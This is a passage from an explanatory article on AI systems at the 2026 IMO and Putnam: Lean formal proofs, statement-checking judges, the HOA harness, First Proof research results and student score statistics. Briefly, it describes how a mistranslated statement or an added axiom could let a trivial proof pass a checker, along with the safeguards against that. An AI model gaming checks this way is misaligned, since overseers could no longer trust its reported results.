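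AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve Putnam problems by the end of that contest and the other four over the next few days. It was faster at the IMO, where Axiom Math had published Lean proofs of all six problems by 17 July, one day after the second exam and four days before Huawei announced its score. The system was not an official entrant, but anyone with Lean can check its proofs, unlike Celia's.

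### What the kernel cannot check

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't detect a bad translation because it has no access to the original problem. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, and the system writes both the Lean statement and the proof. Someone still has to compare the statement with the original problem.

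A small omission in translating a problem into Lean can make it trivial to prove. Problem 6 asks for a proof that the sequence repeats its pattern for some positive T and L. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so if the translation asks for natural numbers T and L but omits the word "positive", T = 0 and L = 0 satisfy it, because every term equals itself plus 0. The kernel would then accept a proof of a line or two that proves nothing about the sequence.

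Problems that ask for an answer carry a different risk. A formal version of Problem 3 has to include the formula 2ⁿ ÷ (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) for the greatest length Liu can guarantee. A system could instead state that this length is the largest number in the set of lengths Liu can guarantee, which is true and easy to prove but only repeats the question.

Leang and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their system, Magenta, divides the work among several models. One solves the problem in ordinary language, a second translates the problem and the answer into Lean, and a third, the statement judge, compares the translation with the original. A fourth model writes the Lean proof only after this comparison.

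They tested the judge on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number. With the judge, the system produced Lean proofs for 19 problems, all with the right answer. Without it, the system proved 11 statements, but five had the wrong answer, so their proofs were valid but didn't prove what the problem asked for. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

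Removing the judge also reduced the number of proofs, probably because the system spent time trying to prove bad translations that were impossible to prove. The danger may be greater on the IMO than the experiment suggests, because a wrong final number exposes a bad translation on the AIME, but three of the IMO problems have no answer to compare.

The judge is a language model, so Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate". The proof certainly fits the formal statement, which probably matches the problem.

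For the IMO, Magenta also used a larger model, K2-Horizon-375B, to compare each Lean proof with its explanation in ordinary language and send back explanations that did not support the same conclusion. The researchers had found that a Lean proof could be complete while the explanation still had gaps, because the model that writes the Lean proof can fill them in on its own. An IMO marker would read the explanation and take off points for the gaps.

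Leang and colleagues describe K2-Horizon-7B as the smallest model reported to solve all six problems, but credit for the result belongs to the whole group of models they used. K2-Horizon-7B wrote the solutions with help from a translator with 32 billion parameters, judges based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the 375-billion-parameter model. When Lean rejected a proof, one of the judges decided whether the mathematics or only the code was wrong, and K2-Horizon-7B tried again only if the mathematics was wrong. Judging by Cline's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash can solve at least three of the problems on its own.

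### Shared statements and Humanize Olympiad Agents

One way to avoid bad translations is to settle the formal statements before anyone tries to prove them. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) published his own Lean versions of the problems and argued that AI systems working from formal statements should all use the same ones. Otherwise nobody can compare their results, since one translation may be much easier to prove than another.

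*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used the formal statements of the 2026 problems published by Axiom Math. Its open-source harness, HOA, has a worker that writes the Lean proof and a reviewer that examines it. The reviewer sees the proof and the original problem but not the worker's reasoning. It can't edit anything, so the worker makes every repair.

A separate program, Comparator, then checks that the theorem is still the agreed one and runs the kernel. It also restricts which axioms, or assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, can be used. Without that restriction, a system could add the desired conclusion as a new axiom and "prove" it in one line.

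A problem counted as solved only if Comparator accepted the proof, and partial credit did not exist. The table compares HOA with Codex alone.

| Model | Solved with Codex | Solved with HOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 4 |

Kimi K3 needed HOA for these problems, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Kimi K3 solved four problems with Codex and also got full marks from Cline on four.

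A test on 50 Putnam problems gives a better idea of why the tools help. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a Lean proof in a single reply, GPT-5.6 Sol solved three problems and Kimi K3 solved one. With Codex, which let the models run Lean and read its error messages, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46 but Kimi K3 solved only four. With HOA, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50 and Kimi K3 solved 47. These provisional figures suggest that writing a long Lean proof without running it is about as hard as writing a long computer program without testing it, even for a model that can do the mathematics. Claude Opus 5 could prove all six IMO problems in a single reply because it wrote in ordinary language.

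Zhang and colleagues note that HOA also used more computation, so the design of the workflow may not explain the whole gain. They also say they can't rule out contamination, meaning that a model had seen the problems or their solutions in training. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of Axiom Math's translations, since Comparator would approve a proof of the agreed statement even if that statement were faulty.

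### What a perfect score says about research

Some systems that solve olympiad problems can also do research. Axios reports that five leading journals have accepted papers with proofs by AxiomProver, although people wrote the surrounding text. But readers cannot tell from the IMO scores which systems can do research.

The clearest evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research with unpublished solutions. In October 2026 it gave ten such problems to five systems, which each had 24 hours and no human help. The organisers knew that every problem had a solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Wrong answers lost points, so submitting nothing was better than guessing.

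First Proof (2026) reports these results for three of the systems:

| System | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a harness around GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 | $36 |
| A system built on Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

Every proof the Kimi K3 system submitted had major errors, and the reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Yet Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both solved all six IMO problems in HOA. An exam can't measure the gap between models that all get full marks, and for these two types of problem the gap turned out to be very large.

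The harness may explain part of the difference, because the Kimi K3 system at First Proof was not HOA. GPT-6 Astra is also newer than the GPT model in the IMO tests. But a weaker harness alone probably doesn't explain why the Kimi K3 system scored zero at a cost of $2,000, when GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 with no special harness.

The two kinds of problem also require different knowledge. An IMO problem can be solved in a page or two using only school methods, which is partly why a committee chose it. A research problem may depend on theorems scattered across the literature, which a solver has to know about, apply correctly and cite. Even the strongest systems had trouble with citation. The reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's responses also got negative average scores for their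 writing.

The best systems have nevertheless improved quickly. In the previous round, in June, the top system solved six or seven of ten problems, according to Scientific American. It was built around a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" of other companies' models when it got stuck. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems in October than in June, at a lower cost. The next round, in January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail.

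## How the contestants did, and what the comparison shows

The six problems still separated the students, though no longer the strongest AI models. Seven of the 666 contestants scored 42, and nine others scored between 36 and 41. A score of 35, the value of five complete solutions, tied for 17th place in the ranking of the IMO (2026). *2026年第67届国际数学奥林匹克（IMO2026）闭幕式举行* (任, 2026) counts 349 medals and 141 honourable mentions, which leaves 176 contestants without an award. None of them solved a problem completely, because anyone without a medal who does so receives an honourable mention.

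### The seven perfect scores

The contestants with 42 points were

- Leyan Deng, Che Liu and Bolun Zhang of China,
- Liam Reddy and Alexander Wang of the United States,
- Hyun-joon Lee of South Korea, and
- Alex Chui of the United Kingdom.

Deng also scored 42 in 2025 and is the fifth Chinese contestant with two perfect scores, according to *2026 IMO中国满分屠榜，上海中学横扫金牌，团体总分232分第26次登顶* (钟, 2026). Deng and Zhang both attend Shanghai High School, which hosted the contest. Lee won gold for the second year in a row, as Asia Business Daily's *Korea Achieves Overall Sixth Place at International Mathematical Olympiad* reports, and Wang was at the IMO for the fourth time, according to MAA. Arina Prokudina of Russia came closest to a perfect score, with 41 points and one point lost on Problem 3, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

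### Which problems were hardest

The table adds up the marks that the IMO (2026) and the British Mathematical Olympiad published for the 54 members of nine teams, which finished first to fourth, equal eighth (two teams), 28th, 38th and 57th. The last three columns give the official marks of the AI entries.

| Problem | Mean of 54 students | Full marks | Zeros | Celia | dots-note-3.0 | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
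| 1 | 6.8 | 50 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 26 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 8 | 23 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 46 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 34 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 14 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

These 54 students are much stronger than the average contestant. They make up a twelfth of the field but won 24 of the 55 gold medals, and they include every perfect scorer except Lee. Their median mark on Problem 5 was 7, compared with 2 among all contestants, so the averages for the whole field are almost certainly lower than theirs.

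Problem 3 was the hardest for these students on all three measures. But the nine teams together scored only seven points fewer on it than on Problem 6, and the order might be different among all 666 contestants. Asia Business Daily also singles out Problems 2, 3 and 6 as notably harder than in previous years.

Team scores on Problems 3 and 6 drop quickly below the very top teams. Each team could earn up to 42 points on a problem.

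| Team | Place | Problem 1 | Problem 3 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 42 | 35 | 36 |
| United States | 2 | 42 | 27 | 30 |
| Russia | 3 | 42 | 19 | 19 |
| Singapore | 4 | 42 | 10 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | equal 8 | 42 | 8 | 11 |
| North Korea | equal 8 | 41 | 7 | 3 |
| Australia | 28 | 42 | 4 | 7 |

Singapore placed fourth overall but earned less than a quarter of the available points on Problem 3. Chui earned 7 of the United Kingdom's 8 points on that problem and 7 of its 11 on Problem 6. One Australian contestant earned all 4 of the team's points on Problem 3, and another earned 6 of its 7 on Problem 6 (IMO, 2026).

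In these nine teams, every student who solved both Problem 3 and Problem 6 also solved the other four. Two more students, Yuxuan Peng of China and Andrej Ševera, whose team came 38th, solved Problem 3 but got only 1 point each on Problem 6. Ševera still won gold with 29 points, despite scoring 0 on Problem 2.

### Was the order the same for AI?

Celia and dots-note-3.0 scored 7 on every problem, so their marks don't show which problems were hardest for them, and neither company has published how much computation each proof took. NVIDIA's system, however, needed the fewest tokens to reach a proof of Problem 1, followed by Problems 4, 5 and 2, which is also the order of the students' average scores from highest to lowest. It failed on Problems 3 and 6, where the students did worst.

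The problems ranked in a similar order for the eight public models in Cline's test. The models' average marks were 7 on Problem 1, 6.5 on Problem 5, 6.4 on Problem 4, 3.8 on Problem 2, 3.6 on Problem 3 and 3.4 on Problem 6. Problems 4 and 5 swapped places, as did Problems 3 and 6, but the margins are too small to mean much with eight models.

The problems that were hard for people and for AI matched less closely a year earlier. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the two for the 2025 problems, using a difficulty scale by Evan Chen on which 5 is very easy for an IMO problem and 50 is "brutal". Problem 1, about lines covering a triangular array of points, was rated 5. A student had to notice that one of the lines must cover a whole side of the triangle, which reduces the problem to a smaller triangle. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, tried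 several public models, and none solved it. The experimental Google and OpenAI models solved it, but used paragraphs of algebra for a step that takes Chen one sentence. Epoch AI suspects that the models lacked the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle.

Problem 4 in 2026 also combined combinatorics with a geometric picture, and seven of Cline's eight models got full marks on it. But its solution depends mainly on adding and subtracting angles, so it may not have tested the same weakness.

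### What the partial marks were probably for

The 54 students' marks fall into clear clusters, which give some idea of the marking schemes. The table shows how many students received each mark on three of the problems.

| Mark | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 23 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Problem 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 34 |
| Problem 6 | 19 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

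On Problem 3, as many students got 4 points as got 7, while only one student each got 2, 3 and 5. So many students got 4 that it must have been the mark for a specific result, most likely a full proof of one of the two bounds, though it is unclear from the marks which one. The ten students who got 1 point may have found the formula or worked out the small cases without proving either bound.

Eight students scored 5 on Problem 5, which suggests that they made the same kind of omission. An obvious guess is that they left out the case of fixed points, a gap that would fit a two-point deduction.

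Scores on Problem 6 were close to all or nothing. Nobody in these teams scored 3, 4 or 5, which makes sense for a problem with one difficult step. The International Mathematical Olympiad's marks for the team in 57th place are typical of the rest of the field, with two students scoring 1 and four scoring 0.

Mathematicians unofficially gave 4 points to NVIDIA's late proof of Problem 6, but the official markers gave none of these 54 students a 4. The proof may have contained an unusual kind of partial progress, or it might have earned a quite different mark under the official scheme.

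Based on the contestants' marks listed by the International Mathematical Olympiad, Dmitrii Grishko of Russia and Ung Yol Kim of North Korea each got the same mark as NVIDIA's entry on every problem. Both scored 30 points and tied for 34th place, ahead of about 95 percent of the contestants.

In the same ranking, Claude Fable 5's unofficial score of 41 would have tied for eighth place and Kimi K3's 35 for 17th. The lowest score among Cline's eight models, 16 for Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, would have tied for 314th and earned a bronze medal. These placings depend on how accurately Cline's AI graders marked the solutions.

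### Time, tools and computing power

A sceptic can fairly argue that the AI entries took a different contest with the same questions. An IMO score measures what one young person can do alone, from memory, in two timed sessions. None of the AI entries worked under those conditions.

Time is the least obvious difference, because NVIDIA's system had the same hours as the students. But students had to divide those hours between problems, with an average of 90 minutes for each. Four of the 54 students scored at least 4 points more on Problem 3 than on Problem 2, although Problem 3 was harder. Some of them had probably given up on Problem 2 early or never had time to return to it. NVIDIA's system could spend most of each session on its one unsolved problem.

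A machine also doesn't get tired. But extra hours after the deadline did not help NVIDIA's entry on Problem 3. A time limit hurts someone who has an idea and needs time to complete it much more than it hurts a system that lacks the idea.

Tools seem to matter less than one might expect. Claude Opus 5 succeeded without them, though its result is unofficial, so it is hard to attribute RedNote's and Huawei's perfect scores mainly to software. A program that checks thousands of cases would still give a student a real advantage on Problem 3. Without Python, RedNote might have lost some points or scored the same.

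The difference in computing power is harder to dismiss. NVIDIA used about 530 graphics processors, nearly one for every contestant in Shanghai, while the students had nothing similar.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol's $3 run for Cline suggests that a perfect score did not require heavy computing by the end of the summer. If that result is representative, the objection about computing applies to how particular companies ran their entries in July and will weaken as models improve.

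Models and contestants also differ in how they prepare. A model may have read most published olympiad problems, far more than any student could. But the strongest contestants have trained for years, and some had already competed in several IMOs. Students and models can both use methods learned from old problems, and no IMO rule limits how much a contestant may have studied.

### Choosing one proof from many

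The most serious difference is that an AI entry can make hundreds of separate attempts and submit only the best one. The students' marks show how much such selection can raise a score.

The table compares the members' individual scores with the score their team would get for a joint entry made up of the best of its six scripts for each problem.

| Team | Average member | Best member | Joint entry |
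|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.5 | 42 | 42 |
| Russia | 32.7 | 41 | 41 |
| Singapore | 28.2 | 39 | 39 |
| United Kingdom | 27.2 | 42 | 42 |
| North Korea | 27.2 | 34 | 36 |
| Australia | 22.5 | 29 | 38 |
| Team in 38th place | 20.3 | 29 | 36 |

Australia's joint entry gains the most over the team's best member. Nobody on the team scored more than 29, but because its members solved different problems, the joint entry would have 38 points, enough for equal 12th place among individuals. Singapore's joint entry only matches Boyang Brian Xiao's own score, because Xiao had the team's highest mark on every problem. Still, every joint entry scores much higher than the team's average member, and each combines only six attempts, compared with the 384 that NVIDIA's system made in its first round.

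These joint entries have an unrealistic advantage because their scripts were chosen using the official marks. Six students choosing without knowing the marks would sometimes submit a persuasive wrong proof instead of a correct one. An official AI entrant must also choose without knowing the marks, so it can get a strong entry from many weak attempts only if it can tell which attempt is right, which is itself a mathematical skill.

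This kind of selection predates the 2026 contest. Epoch AI notes that MathArena's 2025 tests had each model write 32 solutions and then compare them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. MathArena found that this significantly improved results. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best public model it tested, fully solved only one of the harder problems and earned partial credit on others.

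Students also choose among their attempts, though on a smaller scale. A contestant may try five approaches on rough paper and write up only the fifth, and the markers do not deduct points for the other four. But one person has to make those attempts one after another within the same few hours, and carries disappointment and fixed ideas from each attempt into the next.

### The argument from equal marking

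Despite these differences, one can defend the comparison on the grounds that a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was found. The IMO's markers graded the AI proofs by the same standard as the students' and gave full marks to all twelve from Huawei and RedNote.

Epoch AI made a similar argument about the 2025 results. It thought the five problems the AI systems solved that year required no new ability, but it was impressed by the systems' reliability. Each company could submit only one proof per problem, and no computer program could check an ordinary written proof, yet the experimental models produced five proofs without a logical gap.

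The students' marks are one way to test how unusual such reliability is. Across all six problems, the 54 students received 178 marks of 7 and nine marks of 6. If a 6 usually means an essentially complete solution with a small flaw, about one in 20 finished solutions contained one. A student who had solved twelve problems would then have roughly a 55 percent chance of losing no points. Twelve clean proofs are therefore a good result but well within a careful student's reach, whereas solving Problems 3 and 6 at all was much rarer.

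The equal-marking argument holds for the marks themselves. A 7 on Problem 3 means that the written proof is complete, whether it is RedNote's or Chui's. The argument does not extend to medals and rankings, which compare people who worked under the same restrictions. Calling Celia a joint winner would be like giving a mental arithmetic prize to someone who got every answer right with a calculator. The fairest comparison puts the proofs side by side and leaves the AI entries out of the ranking.

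On that basis, The Standard's headline, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, is slightly misleading, because the best AI proofs scored the same as those of seven students and higher than those of the other 659. In 2025, the best AI systems scored 35, while five students got full marks.

### What people said about the results

Most of the public comment on the AI entries came from the companies. The Standard reports that RedNote said it was "delighted" with the result, which it called "extremely challenging" to achieve.

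The IMO was more reserved. In the sentence that Huawei quoted, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, only confirmed the score. According to Dawn, the previous year he had also called Google DeepMind's proofs "astonishing in many respects" and said that the graders found most of them easy to follow.

任's account of the closing ceremony on 20 July is about the students and does not mention AI. According to 任, Dolinar praised the organisation of the contest and thanked everyone involved. 刘若川, a vice-president of the Chinese Mathematical Society, urged the contestants not to dwell on their results and to keep their curiosity about mathematics.

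The clearest reaction from a contestant to an AI entry was the champion's praise for the elegance of RedNote's solution to Problem 3.
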